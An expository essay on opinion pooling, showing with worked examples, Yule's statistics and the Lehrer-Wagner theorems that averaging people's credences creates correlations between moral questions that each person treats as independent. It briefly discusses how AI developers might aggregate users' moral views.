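# Spurious correlations between moral questions created by averaging people's credences

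## Credences, averages and independence between moral questions

Opinion pooling combines several people's degrees of belief into one set for the whole group. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have studied it since at least the 1960s, mostly for factual questions such as the chance of rain or the spread of a disease. The most familiar method is to take an average. However, two questions that every member regards as unrelated will usually be related in the average. This follows from the arithmetic, so it happens with moral questions as well as factual ones.

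### Two people and two claims

Claim A is that animal suffering counts as much as equal human suffering. Claim B is that beings in the far future count as much as those alive now. Ruth's degree of belief in each claim is 0.9 and Carl's is 0.1, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Philosophers call such a number a credence, or a moral credence when the claim is moral.

For all their disagreement, Ruth and Carl share one view, which is that the truth of either claim would tell them nothing about the other. Ruth would stay at 0.9 on B whether A turned out true or false, and Carl would stay at 0.1. In the language of probability, A and B are independent for each of them: the person's credence in "A and B" equals the product of the person's credences in A and in B. For Ruth that product is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and for Carl it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. (Not everyone would see the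 matter this way. Someone who accepts both claims because of a single principle of impartiality would find B more credible after accepting A, and a link between the claims in the group's opinion would then surprise nobody. The example sets such people aside.)

Two yes-or-no questions have four possible combinations of answers, or states. The table shows each person's credence in each state and the simple average of the two people's credences. For comparison, the last column shows the credences of a group that gives each claim 0.5 and treats the claims as independent.

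| State | Ruth | Carl | Average | Independent, with 0.5 in each claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| A true, B false | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| A false, B true | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| A false, B false | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Each of the four numbers in a column is a joint credence, meaning a credence in a combination of answers. Adding the two rows in which A is true gives the marginal credence in A, which is the credence in A regardless of B. This is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9 for Ruth and 0.41 + 0.09 = 0.5 for the average. The average credence in B is also 0.5, so each claim taken separately looks like a case of indecision. But the average credence in both claims together is 0.41, well above the 0.25 that independence would require.

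The gap is easier to see in a conditional credence, the credence in one claim on the supposition that another is true. The standard definition of the credence in B given A is the credence in "A and B" divided by the credence in A. The averaged credences give 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82 for B given A, and 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18 for B given that A is false. Conditioning on A means adopting the credence in B given A as one's new credence in B after learning that A is true. Suppose a committee adopts the averaged credences and then hears an argument that establishes A but isn't about B. By conditioning, the committee raises its credence in B from 0.5 to 0.82. Ruth and Carl would not change their credences in B after hearing the same argument, so the average of those credences would still be 0.5.

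The calculation is correct. One person thinks both claims are probably true and the other thinks both are probably false, so an equally weighted average of their credences puts most of the credence on the two states in which the claims are both true or both false.

### The linear pool

The usual name for this kind of averaging is linear pooling, and the general rule allows some people to count for more than others. Each person receives a weight, a number that is zero or more, and the weights add up to one. The group's credence in any claim X is then

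P(X) = w₁P₁(X) + w₂P₂(X) + … + wₙPₙ(X),

where P₁(X) is the first person's credence in X, w₁ is that person's weight, and so on through the group. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the rule to a 1961 paper by Stone, or even to Laplace. The table uses weights of one half each. Unequal weights change the size of the effect without removing it. If Ruth has weight 0.75 and Carl 0.25, the pool gives each claim 0.7 and the pair 0.61, where independence would require 0.49, and the credence in B given A is about 0.87. Only when one person has all the weight does the link vanish from this example, because the pool is then simply that person's opinion. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), which credits the point to Laddaga in 1977 and to Lehrer and Wagner in 1983, puts the general lesson as a matter of what usually happens: claims independent for every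 member are usually not independent in the linear pool.

If a survey collects only marginal credences, one claim at a time, the averages still come out at 0.5 and 0.5, as in the table, because linear pooling gives the same marginal credences whether one averages first and then adds up the rows or does it the other way round. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) calls this the marginalization effect and counts it against the method because it wastes information. In the paper's example, a man who wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California asks two professors, and also asks them how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. Their answers about extraterrestrials can show which professor deserves all the weight on the residence question, but anyone who looks only at the answers about residence misses this.

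The survey doesn't determine Ruth and Carl's joint credences. An analyst who multiplies the two averages gets 0.25 for both claims being true, while one who asks Ruth and Carl for their joint credences and averages those gets 0.41. Both analysts can truthfully report that the group's average credence in each claim is 0.5.

### Other things called independence

Independence between claims is a feature of one set of credences, whether Ruth's, Carl's or the pool's. Independence between people depends instead on whether Ruth and Carl reasoned separately from separate evidence, or read the same books and persuaded each other. This doesn't change the arithmetic of the table, but it does change how much their opinions are worth as evidence. Dietrich and List describe a panel of climate experts who each give 0.9 to some event. If all of them reason from the same information, 0.9 is a sensible credence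 for the panel. If each has private evidence that raised a much lower starting credence to 0.9, the panel as a whole has more evidence than any member, so its credence should be above 0.9, which averaging can't produce.

Much of the literature also uses "independence" for a requirement on pooling rules. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (Dietrich and List 2017) uses the name for the axiom that the group's credence in a claim must depend only on the members' credences in that same claim. A clearer name is eventwise pooling. The linear pool satisfies it, since the group's 0.41 for "A and B" is the average of Ruth's 0.81 and Carl's 0.01. Multiplying the averaged credences in A and in B violates it, because the result depends on what people think of each claim separately. Suppose Ruth had credence 0.81 in A, Carl had 0.01, and both were certain of B. Their credences in "A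 and B" would still be 0.81 and 0.01, but the product of the averages would be 0.41 × 1 = 0.41 instead of 0.25.

So a rule can fail to keep claims independent because it satisfies the axiom called "independence". Dietrich and List note this conflict.

The philosopher David Christensen uses "independence" in another sense. Under his "independence condition", people who disagree should assess the explanations for their disagreement without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed matter. The condition concerns how to treat an opponent and places no constraint on whether A bears on B.

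### Why average moral credences

Some of the reasons for pooling are practical. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) imagine three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. They ask what the three should tell a policymaker, or what credence they should act on if they must act together. A charity's board that must divide a budget between animal welfare and the long-term future is in a similar position with respect to A and B. Its members can't each act on their own credences, because there is only one budget.

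Other reasons concern what an individual should believe. In a well-known case of Christensen's, two friends work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they are equally good at sums and have seen the same bill, neither seems entitled to assume that the other made the mistake. Adam Elga concluded from such cases that a person should think each party equally likely to be right, which is known as the equal weight view. Elkin and Pettigrew describe the simple average as a natural way to put that view into practice. Whether the same reasoning applies to morality is a separate question. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, examines what follows for moral beliefs if people must revise their judgment whenever someone they should regard as an equal on the matter disagrees. *Moral disagreement and higher-order evidence*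 describes the standard form of this position as requiring people either to suspend judgment or to move toward the mean of the two credences, and rejects it in favor of an account meant to avoid its skeptical results.

Dietrich and List distinguish a compromise, which members of a group adopt only when they speak or act for the group, from a consensus, which they adopt as their own opinion. Ruth and Carl can accept the average as a compromise and still think that A has no bearing on B. But if they adopt it as a consensus, both now believe that A makes B much more likely, which neither believed before. Dietrich and List also argue that linear pooling can be justified procedurally, as a fair representation of what people think, but not epistemically, as a way to track truth or evidence. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to use the pooled credences to learn about morality itself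 and not only about the people in the group.

The method still has a decent practical record. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), averaging forecasts frequently beats more elaborate methods, which tend to fit the quirks of past data, although geometric averaging has typically done better still on real forecasts. It is hard to rely on that record here because people can eventually check a forecast of rain, but nobody has a comparable list of settled moral questions against which to score Ruth and Carl.

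### Why an AI developer might do it

Developers of systems that will face moral questions have to handle disagreement among users about the answers. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes three ways to do this. The designer can apply a moral theory and largely ignore the details of the disagreement, look for a compromise between the parties, or treat their disagreement as evidence about what is morally true. The evidential approach leads most directly to pooled credences. In Robinson's example, Emma thinks that she and Fred have an obligation to give their vacation money to charity, and Fred thinks they don't. A system might assign the obligation a credence of 0.5 and then recommend the donation as a precaution, if breaching a real obligation would be much worse than giving money away unnecessarily. Robinson doubts that the wisdom of crowds carries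 over to ethics. If finding the right moral theory is like finding the right physics, counting opinions would produce a folk morality about as accurate as folk physics.

Work on AI and moral uncertainty already uses a version of this step. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) treat the share of a population that endorses a moral theory as the system's credence in it, so an even split between two theories gives 0.5 to each. They cite several earlier papers that use moral uncertainty to aggregate the values of different groups. Treating shares as credences is linear pooling with each person assigned a credence of 1 or 0. This is harmless enough on a single question, but it can create a perfect correlation between two. If half of a population accepts both A and B and the other half rejects both, the pooled credence is 0.5 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.5 in their conjunction, so the credence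 in B given A is 1. Yet each person's credences trivially satisfy the product rule, since 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 0 = 0.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to treat moral intuitions as data and to recognize that one can aim for "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". That gives a developer a reason to care about moral credences, but the document does not propose averaging anyone's. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people living in 19 countries to rank possible responses to sensitive prompts, compared the rankings with its written rules for model behavior, and changed some of the rules. Those data are rankings, not credences, but they have a gap similar to the one in a survey of marginal credences. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged differences in behavior in isolation,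 without weighing tradeoffs between principles. Developers can also pool moral views without deliberately choosing a rule for doing so. Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods tend to handle moral uncertainty by aggregating across people, often implicitly or indirectly.

### Is the 0.82 a mistake?

It is easy to argue that the correlation is spurious. No member of the group thinks that A supports B, and the link depends on who happens to be in the group. If we replace Ruth and Carl with one person who has 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B and another who has the reverse, the average is again 0.5 on each claim, but the credence in B given A is now 0.18. A now counts against B, whereas it supported B in the first group, though no one in either group has offered an argument connecting the two claims. Elkin and Pettigrew regard the loss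 of agreed independence as a defect of linear pooling.

Dietrich and List are less sure that a group must keep every independence its members agree on, since some of these agreements may be accidental rather than based on insight into how the questions are connected. An observer who does not know whether to trust Ruth or Carl might reasonably treat the truth of A as evidence that Ruth is reliable, and so as some reason to believe B. On that view, the 0.82 reflects something about the two people's reliability, even if the questions about animals and the far future are not directly connected.

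Whether the correlation matters depends partly on the decision. A decision that depends only on A, or only on B, uses 0.5 under either treatment, so the choice of treatment makes no difference until somebody learns something about the other claim. But the full case for a program to spare animals in the far future from suffering needs both claims to be true. The board that averages joint credences gives that a probability of 0.41, while the board that multiplies the averages gives it 0.25.

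## Calculating the correlation that averaging creates

Ruth and Carl's average credence in "A and B" is 0.16 higher than it would be if A and B were independent in the pool. This excess is the covariance of A and B in the pool, which is the credence in both claims minus the product of the credences in each. A positive covariance means that each claim makes the other more credible, a negative one means that each makes the other less credible, and zero means independence. Ruth and Carl each have a covariance of zero, so the whole 0.16 must come from the differences between them, and it can be calculated using only their separate credences in A and in B.

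### From differences between people to a link between claims

Write pᵢ for person i's credence in A, qᵢ for the same person's credence in B, and wᵢ for the person's weight. The pool's credences in the two claims are the weighted averages

p̄ = Σ wᵢpᵢ and q̄ = Σ wᵢqᵢ,

where Σ means adding up over everyone in the group. Since each person treats the claims as independent, person i's credence in "A and B" is pᵢqᵢ, and the pool's is the weighted average of these products. Therefore

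pooled covariance = Σ wᵢpᵢqᵢ − p̄q̄.

Now take each person's distance from the average on A, multiply it by the same person's distance from the average on B, and average the results:

Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)(qᵢ − q̄) = Σ wᵢpᵢqᵢ − q̄ Σ wᵢpᵢ − p̄ Σ wᵢqᵢ + p̄q̄ Σ wᵢ.

On the right, Σ wᵢpᵢ is p̄, Σ wᵢqᵢ is q̄, and the weights sum to one. The last three terms therefore come to −p̄q̄ − p̄q̄ + p̄q̄, or −p̄q̄, which leaves exactly the pooled covariance:

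pooled covariance = Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)(qᵢ − q̄).

The right-hand side is the between-person covariance, which is positive when people who are more confident than average in A tend to be more confident than average in B. It describes the group's members, but linear pooling turns it into a covariance between the claims themselves. Ruth is 0.4 above the average on both claims and Carl is 0.4 below it on both, so each contributes a product of 0.16, and the covariance is the average of these products, 0.16.

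A lottery with the same numbers helps explain the result. A fair coin toss picks Ruth or Carl, and then one of the four states is drawn using that person's credences as the chances. Each state has the same probability as in the pool. Someone who learns that A is true should be 90% sure that the coin picked Ruth, because her credence in A is nine times Carl's. The probability of B is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, the conditional credence found earlier.

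The derivation does not depend on why the credences differ. If Ruth gives a high number to almost any claim on a survey and Carl gives a low one, their answering habits produce the same 0.16 as a real disagreement about animals and the far future would.

For two people with weights w and 1 − w the formula becomes simpler. The first person's distance from the average on A is (1 − w)(p₁ − p₂) and the second's is −w(p₁ − p₂), with matching expressions for B. Substituting these gives

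pooled covariance = w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂).

With equal weights, this is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, it is 0.1875 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.12, which is the difference between 0.61 and 0.49 in the unequally weighted example.

### Yule's mixed records

Statisticians knew this result long before anyone applied it to opinions. In *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics* (1903), the British statistician Udny Yule considered what happens when someone merges records from two populations. He supposed that half of all fathers and sons have some trait, but only 10% of mothers and daughters, and that in both kinds of pair the child is equally likely to have it whether or not the parent does. Both members have the trait in 25% of the father–son pairs and 1% of the mother–daughter pairs. If the two records are the same size, both members have it in 13% of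 the merged pairs, compared with 9% if the trait were independent in parent and child. About 43% of the children of parents with the trait have it themselves, against 30% of all children. This happens because the parents with the trait are mostly fathers, and the record pairs fathers only with sons. A reader of the merged record would wrongly conclude that the trait runs in families.

The two-person formula gives the same excess, 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04. Yule's general expression uses counts of people, but dividing it by the total number turns it into w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂), where w is the share of one sex. The arithmetic is the same for credences as for populations. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* averages two opinions about a pair of coin tosses, one with a 0.1 chance of heads on each toss and the other with 0.5, and gets the same four numbers as Yule's merged record: 0.13, 0.17,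 0.17 and 0.53.

Yule called such an association "illusory" and credited Karl Pearson with the corresponding result for quantities such as height. If two quantities are uncorrelated within each of two records, merging the records creates a "spurious correlation" unless both records have the same mean for at least one of the quantities. This result comes from an 1899 memoir by Pearson, Lee and Bramley-Moore. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) cites the memoir to show that Pearson recognized that a third variable, such as race, can produce a correlation. The warning is about as old as the modern use of correlation. *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule* (Aldrich, 1995) attributes the main interpretations of correlation to Pearson and Yule.

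Yule also gave a remedy for the illusory association. In a trial of an antitoxin, doctors can treat the same proportion of men and of women, which makes one of the two differences in the formula zero. Researchers can't use this remedy for moral opinions, because nobody can assign people their credences in A.

### How strong the correlation is

Covariance is hard to compare across cases because its possible range depends on the pooled credences. To correct for this, it is usually divided by √(p̄(1 − p̄)q̄(1 − q̄)), which gives a correlation coefficient between −1 and 1. For Ruth and Carl this is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. In *On a Novel Method of Regarding the Association of Two Variates Classed*, Pearson restates a formula for two-by-two tables from an earlier memoir of his, and it gives the same number. Because the pool gives A and B equal credence in this example, the coefficient also equals the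 credence in B given A minus the credence in B given not-A, 0.82 − 0.18.

The strength of the correlation depends heavily on how far apart people's credences are. In the table below, two people with equal weights again treat the claims as independent, and one of them has the higher credence in both.

| Credences of the two people | Pooled covariance | Correlation coefficient | Pooled credence in B given A |
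|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

In every row, the person who is more confident in A is also more confident in B, so the correlation across people is perfect. The pooled correlation ranges from negligible to perfect because it depends on the size of the disagreements as well as their direction. Averaging creates little correlation when people disagree mildly, but a noticeable one for Ruth and Carl.

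The size of the correlation depends on the measure used. Yule preferred a coefficient he called Q, though Pearson objected to it at once. Q is also 0 under independence and 1 or −1 when the association is complete, and for Ruth and Carl's pool it is about 0.91. For comparison, *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* reproduces Yule's figures for smallpox in Sheffield in 1887–88. In households that the disease had entered, 7.9% of vaccinated children under ten caught it, against 67.6% of unvaccinated ones, and Q was 0.92. Measured by Q, averaging Ruth's and Carl's credences links A and B about as strongly as vaccination was linked to protection from smallpox in those households, even though neither Ruth nor Carl sees any connection between the claims. Q can differ in size from the first measure, but both are zero in exactly the same cases.

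### When the correlation vanishes

With two people, the product w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂) is zero only if one person has all the weight, the two agree on A, or they agree on B. Elkin and Pettigrew state these conditions as a theorem. Agreement on one claim is enough, however much the two disagree about the other. If Carl came to share Ruth's 0.9 in B but stayed at 0.1 in A, the pooled credences would be 0.5 in A, 0.9 in B and 0.45 in both being true, which is what independence requires.

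In larger groups, disagreements can also cancel out. Suppose Dana and Omar join the group, all four people have equal weight, and each treats the claims as independent.

| Person | Credence in A | Credence in B | Distance from average on A | Distance from average on B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.16 |
| Carl | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.16 |
| Dana | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.16 |
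| Omar | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.16 |

The products sum to zero, and the pooled credence in each of the four states is 0.25. The group is as divided as before on each claim, but a person's view on A no longer helps to predict their view on B. Yule's example has the same structure. Merging father–daughter records with mother–son records would create an illusory "disinheritance" of −0.04, and merging all four kinds of record in equal numbers would leave no association.

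The correlation can cancel out with only three people. If the first has credence 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B, the second has 0.1 and 0.5, and the third has 0.5 and 0.9, averaging keeps the claims independent even though the three disagree about both.

Small changes in the weights undo this cancellation, though. If Ruth and Carl each have weight 0.3, and Dana and Omar 0.2 each, the covariance is 0.032 and the credence in B given A rises from 0.5 to 0.564. In a real group with uneven credences, a covariance of exactly zero would be a coincidence, so it is more useful to ask how close to zero it is.

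### When people do see a link

So far everyone has treated A and B as unrelated. To cover people who don't, write rᵢ for person i's credence in "A and B" and cᵢ for that person's own covariance, rᵢ − pᵢqᵢ. The pool's credence in both claims is then Σ wᵢpᵢqᵢ + Σ wᵢcᵢ, and the earlier derivation goes through with one extra term:

pooled covariance = Σ wᵢcᵢ + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)(qᵢ − q̄).

In words, it is the average of the individual covariances plus the between-person covariance. (The same algebra works with political parties in place of individuals, so it can also split a covariance into a part within parties and a part between them.)

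If everyone has the same credence in A, the between-person term disappears and the pool's covariance is the average of its members' covariances. Someone who sees no link then only weakens the link that others see. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, describes the same effect in data on bones from an excavation. If researchers mistakenly pair some bones from different skeletons, the correlation between paired bones comes out too low.

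But when people disagree about both claims, the between-person term can outweigh a link between the claims that they all accept. *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (Jehle and Fitelson 2009) gives an example in which two people who regard each other as equally competent adopt the simple average of their credences.

| State | Person 1 | Person 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.325 |
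| A true, B false | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| A false, B true | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| A false, B false | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.225 |

Person 1 has credence 0.3 in A, 0.4 in B and 0.10 in both together, so the covariance is 0.10 − (0.3 × 0.4) = −0.02. Person 2 has credences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.55, which give 0.55 − (0.8 × 0.7) = −0.01. Each person therefore treats A as slight evidence against B. The average of their covariances is −0.015. Averaging their credences with equal weights adds a between-person covariance, which is the product of the two weights (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) and the differences between their credences in A (0.5) and in B (0.3), or 0.0375. The pool's covariance is −0.015 + 0.0375 = 0.0225, so A is evidence for B in the averaged credences.

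Conditional credences show the same reversal. Supposing A is true lowers person 1's credence in B from 0.4 to 0.333 and person 2's from 0.7 to 0.6875, but raises the pool's from 0.55 to 0.5909. In the passage about the reversal, Jehle and Fitelson misprint person 2's conditional credence as 0.5909, the pool's figure. They give the correct 0.6875 a few lines earlier, and the conclusion holds with either number. All the correlations in this example are weak (the pool's coefficient is about 0.09), so the example matters mainly because the sign changes. Jehle and Fitelson count this change against simple averaging because shared judgments about how claims are correlated can reflect how evidence bears on those claims.

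Such reversals are instances of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each of several groups disappears or changes direction in the combined data. *Specious rules* (2017), a paper on finding misleading patterns in large datasets, derives an inequality for two groups. Applied to two people, it implies that if neither sees a positive link, the pooled covariance can't exceed the between-person covariance, so a pooled covariance above that limit would show that at least one of them sees a positive link. In Jehle and Fitelson's example, the pooled covariance is 0.0225, below the between-person covariance of 0.0375.

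When people are close to certain about two claims, their views on how the claims are connected make little difference to the pool's covariance. Suppose Ruth and Carl keep their credences of 0.9 and 0.1 but both come to think that A counts against B as strongly as those credences allow. Ruth's credence in both being true must be at least 0.8, so her covariance can't fall below 0.8 − 0.81 = −0.01. Carl can think that the claims exclude each other, but that only lowers his credence in both being true from 0.01 to 0, so his covariance can't fall below −0.01 either. The pool's covariance would still be 0.15, and its credence in B given A would be 0.8, even though Carl now thinks that A rules B out.

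### Yes-or-no answers

As a person's credences in two claims approach 0 or 1, they have less room for their own view of how the claims are connected, and at 0 or 1 they have none. The product rule then holds trivially whether they accept both claims, reject both, or accept one and reject the other (1 × 0 = 0), so each person's own covariance is zero.

Szabo and Modgil in effect take the shortcut of reading "yes" as a credence of 1 and "no" as a credence of 0. In the general formula, the whole correlation then comes from the between-person term. Suppose that 100 people answer questions about A and B. Forty say yes to both, forty say no to both, ten say yes only to A and ten say yes only to B. The pooled credences are these shares: 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 and the correlation coefficient is 0.6, which is exactly the correlation between the answers in the surveyed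 population.

A respondent whose credences in A and B are independent may still think the questions are related. One respondent may accept B because of A, while another accepts the two for separate reasons, but both are recorded as a 1 and a 1. For someone with credence 0 in A, the usual definition gives no credence in B given A, because it would require dividing by zero. The pooled numbers don't show whether respondents think the questions are related either, because Ruth and Carl's average would also be the survey's 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 if each thought that A counted as strongly as possible against B.

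The shortcut also exaggerates the correlation if people are not certain of their answers. Suppose that everyone gives the same answers as before, but "yes" means a credence of 0.8 and "no" means 0.2, and that each respondent treats the claims as independent. Each credence is then only 0.6 times as far from the average, so the covariance is multiplied by 0.36, falling from 0.15 to 0.054. The average credence in each claim is still 0.5, so the correlation coefficient falls from 0.6 to about 0.22.

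## Why no standard pooling rule preserves every shared judgement of independence

In 1977 Robert Laddaga used the correlation to argue against averaging. He was criticizing the philosopher Keith Lehrer's method for reaching a rational consensus, in which the members of a group repeatedly assess one another's expertise until they arrive at a common set of weights, and then adopt the weighted average of their credences. Laddaga objected less to the weights than to averaging of any kind. He argued that "prior theoretical concerns usually determine which events are considered independent", so a method that can override a judgment of independence shared by everyone is badly flawed.

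Lehrer and Wagner (1983) replied in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue* by proving that any method which sets the group's credence in each state separately has the same flaw, unless it copies one person's opinions or violates a requirement that Laddaga also accepted. They then argued that the flaw is nothing to worry about. The proof is sound, and later work extends it to other kinds of rule, but their argument is much less convincing for moral questions such as A and B.

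### Three requirements

Lehrer and Wagner start from a list of states, exactly one of which is true. Each member of the group divides a total credence of 1 among the states. A pooling rule turns the members' credences into credences for the group, and it must do so for every possible combination of them. Pᵢ(s) is person i's credence in state s, and P(s) is the group's.

Both sides of the dispute accepted respect for unanimous zeros. If everyone gives a state no credence, the group must give it none:

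if Pᵢ(s) = 0 for every i, then P(s) = 0.

A group that meets this requirement also respects any shared view that two claims exclude each other. Suppose everyone gives zero credence to the combination "only conscious beings matter morally, and rivers matter morally". The group must then give it zero credence too, even though logic alone doesn't rule it out, since rivers might be conscious.

Eventwise pooling says that the group's credence in a state depends only on the members' credences in that state:

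P(s) = fₛ(P₁(s), …, Pₙ(s)).

Here fₛ is a function that can, at this stage, differ from state to state. It might be an average, a median or something else, provided that the group's credences always sum to one. (Lehrer and Wagner impose the requirement only on states, which is slightly weaker than imposing it on every claim.) Dietrich and List give two practical reasons for pooling this way. A committee can take one question at a time, and nobody can shift its credence in one claim by adding another claim to the agenda. They find the requirement less plausible for compound claims. For example, a group's credence in "snow or wind" should perhaps depend on the members' credences in snow and in wind, and not only on their credences in the disjunction.

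Laddaga's own requirement was independence preservation. For any two claims X and Y,

if Pᵢ(X and Y) = Pᵢ(X)Pᵢ(Y) for every i, then P(X and Y) = P(X)P(Y).

### Why eventwise pooling leads to averages

Lehrer and Wagner showed in 1981 that, with three or more states, only linear pools satisfy both eventwise pooling and respect for unanimous zeros. In *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, Wagner (2014) gives a proof that needs little more than addition.

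Take any three states, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and suppose that everyone gives zero credence to any others. Let x be the list of the members' credences in s₁, and y the list of their credences in s₂. Their credences in s₃ are then 1 − x − y, worked out person by person. The group must give zero to all the other states, so its credences in these three sum to one:

f₁(x) + f₂(y) + f₃(1 − x − y) = 1.

Now suppose that everyone moves all their credence in s₁ over to s₂. The group's credence in s₁ drops to zero, and the sum becomes

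f₂(x + y) + f₃(1 − x − y) = 1.

Nobody's credence in s₃ has changed, so under eventwise pooling the group's credence in s₃ hasn't changed either. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

f₂(x + y) = f₁(x) + f₂(y).

If everyone's credence in s₂ was zero to begin with, this says that f₂(x) = f₁(x). The choice of states was arbitrary, so every state must use the same function f, and

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

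Mathematicians call this Cauchy's functional equation. It makes the group's credence a sum of separate contributions from its members, so we can deal with one person at a time. Let φ(x) be the contribution of one person whose credence in a state is x. Since φ(x + y) = φ(x) + φ(y), φ(1/2) must be half of φ(1), φ(1/3) must be a third of it, and φ(k/m) must be k/m times φ(1) for every fraction k/m from 0 to 1. Contributions are never negative, so φ never falls as x rises, and the same rule must therefore hold for credences that aren't fractions. This gives φ(x) = wx for every credence x, where w = φ(1). Adding up the members' contributions gives the linear pool, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The weights sum to one because a group whose members are all certain of the same state must be certain of it too.

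The proof needs a third state whose credences stay fixed while credence moves between the other two. A single yes-or-no question has only two states, and Lehrer and Wagner note that this allows many rules other than averages. For instance, a group could replace its average credence m for each state with 3m² − 2m³. Averages of 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no" become 0.784 and 0.216, which still sum to one. But if three states have averages of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the rule gives 0.784, 0.104 and 0.028, which sum to only 0.916.

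### Why independence then requires a dictator

Two yes-or-no questions have four states, so only linear pools remain as options for A and B. Lehrer and Wagner use a single set of opinions to show that the only linear pools that preserve independence are dictatorial.

Let Nadia be any member with a positive weight w, and suppose that all the other members share the following credences.

| State | Nadia | Everyone else |
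|---|---|---|
| A true, B false | 1/9 | 4/9 |
| A true, B true | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| A false, B true | 4/9 | 1/9 |
| A false, B false | 2/9 | 2/9 |

Nadia has credence 1/3 in A and 2/3 in B, and the others have 2/3 in A and 1/3 in B. The product is 2/9 in both cases, which is also everyone's credence in "A and B", so all of them treat the claims as independent. The linear pool's credences are

- in A: w/3 + 2(1 − w)/3 = (2 − w)/3
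- in B: 2w/3 + (1 − w)/3 = (1 + w)/3
- in "A and B": 2/9.

The claims stay independent only if (2 − w)(1 + w)/9 equals 2/9. Multiplying out gives 2 + w − w² = 2, or w(1 − w) = 0. Nadia's weight is not zero, so it must be 1, and the group adopts her opinions. Conversely, a rule that always copies Nadia preserves every judgement of independence that she and the others share.

The example also shows how the requirements conflict. Everyone has credence 2/9 in "A and B", so any average of those credences is also 2/9. Averaging moves the credences in A and in B toward each other, and with w = 1/2 both become 1/2. Independence would then require a credence of 1/4 in "A and B", but eventwise pooling doesn't let the group adjust that credence to fit its credences in A and B.

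Lehrer and Wagner's main proof also covers three states. With three states, two claims can be independent only if the person is certain about at least one of them, so the proof uses credences of 0 and 1/2. The four-state version avoids such cases, which might lead some readers to dismiss the result, and it fits two moral questions, which have four states.

In 1972, Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation had proved a weaker version of the 1983 result. His version assumed that a single function pools all credences, including conditional ones.

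### Giving up respect for unanimous zeros

Dropping respect for unanimous zeros does little to avoid the theorem, though a cautious group could have reasons for never ruling anything out completely. According to Wagner's lecture, when the number of states is finite and at least three, the only new rules this allows are those that mix the members' credences with a set of credences fixed independently of them.

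A group could, for example, give half the weight to the average of Ruth's and Carl's credences and half to a fixed 0.25 in each of the four states. Its credence in "A and B" would then be 0.33, still above the 0.25 that independence requires. The mixture can also create a correlation when Ruth and Carl agree about everything, which linear pooling doesn't do. If both became certain of A and of B, the group would have credence 0.75 in each claim and 0.625 in "A and B", compared with 0.5625 under independence.

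Dietrich and List report the general result, published by Wagner in 1984, that eventwise pooling rules do not preserve independence, apart from degenerate ones such as dictatorships. The other degenerate rules make the group certain of one fixed state whatever anyone thinks, which preserves independence but ignores everybody's credences. To see why, suppose people are all certain of the same state. They give every claim a credence of 0 or 1, so they count every claim as independent even of itself, because 1 × 1 = 1 and 0 × 0 = 0. To preserve this, the group must also give every claim a credence of 0 or 1. A mixture that includes fixed credences can do so only if those credences have all the weight and give a single state a credence of 1.

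Eventwise pooling is even more restrictive when people choose their credences from a fixed scale, such as multiples of 0.1 in a survey. Wagner's lecture describes a theorem by Shattuck and Wagner for groups that must use the same scale as their members. With three or more states, the only eventwise rules copy one person or return the same credences regardless of what anyone thinks, even if the rule doesn't have to preserve independence. The average of 0.8 and 0.9 is 0.85, which is not on the scale, and no way of rounding each state separately gives credences that sum to 1 for all possible opinions.

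### Rules that rescale

Geometric pooling isn't eventwise. It takes the weighted geometric mean of the members' credences in each state, then divides the results by their total so they sum to one. The total depends on every state, so the group's credence in one state can change when members change only their credences in other states.

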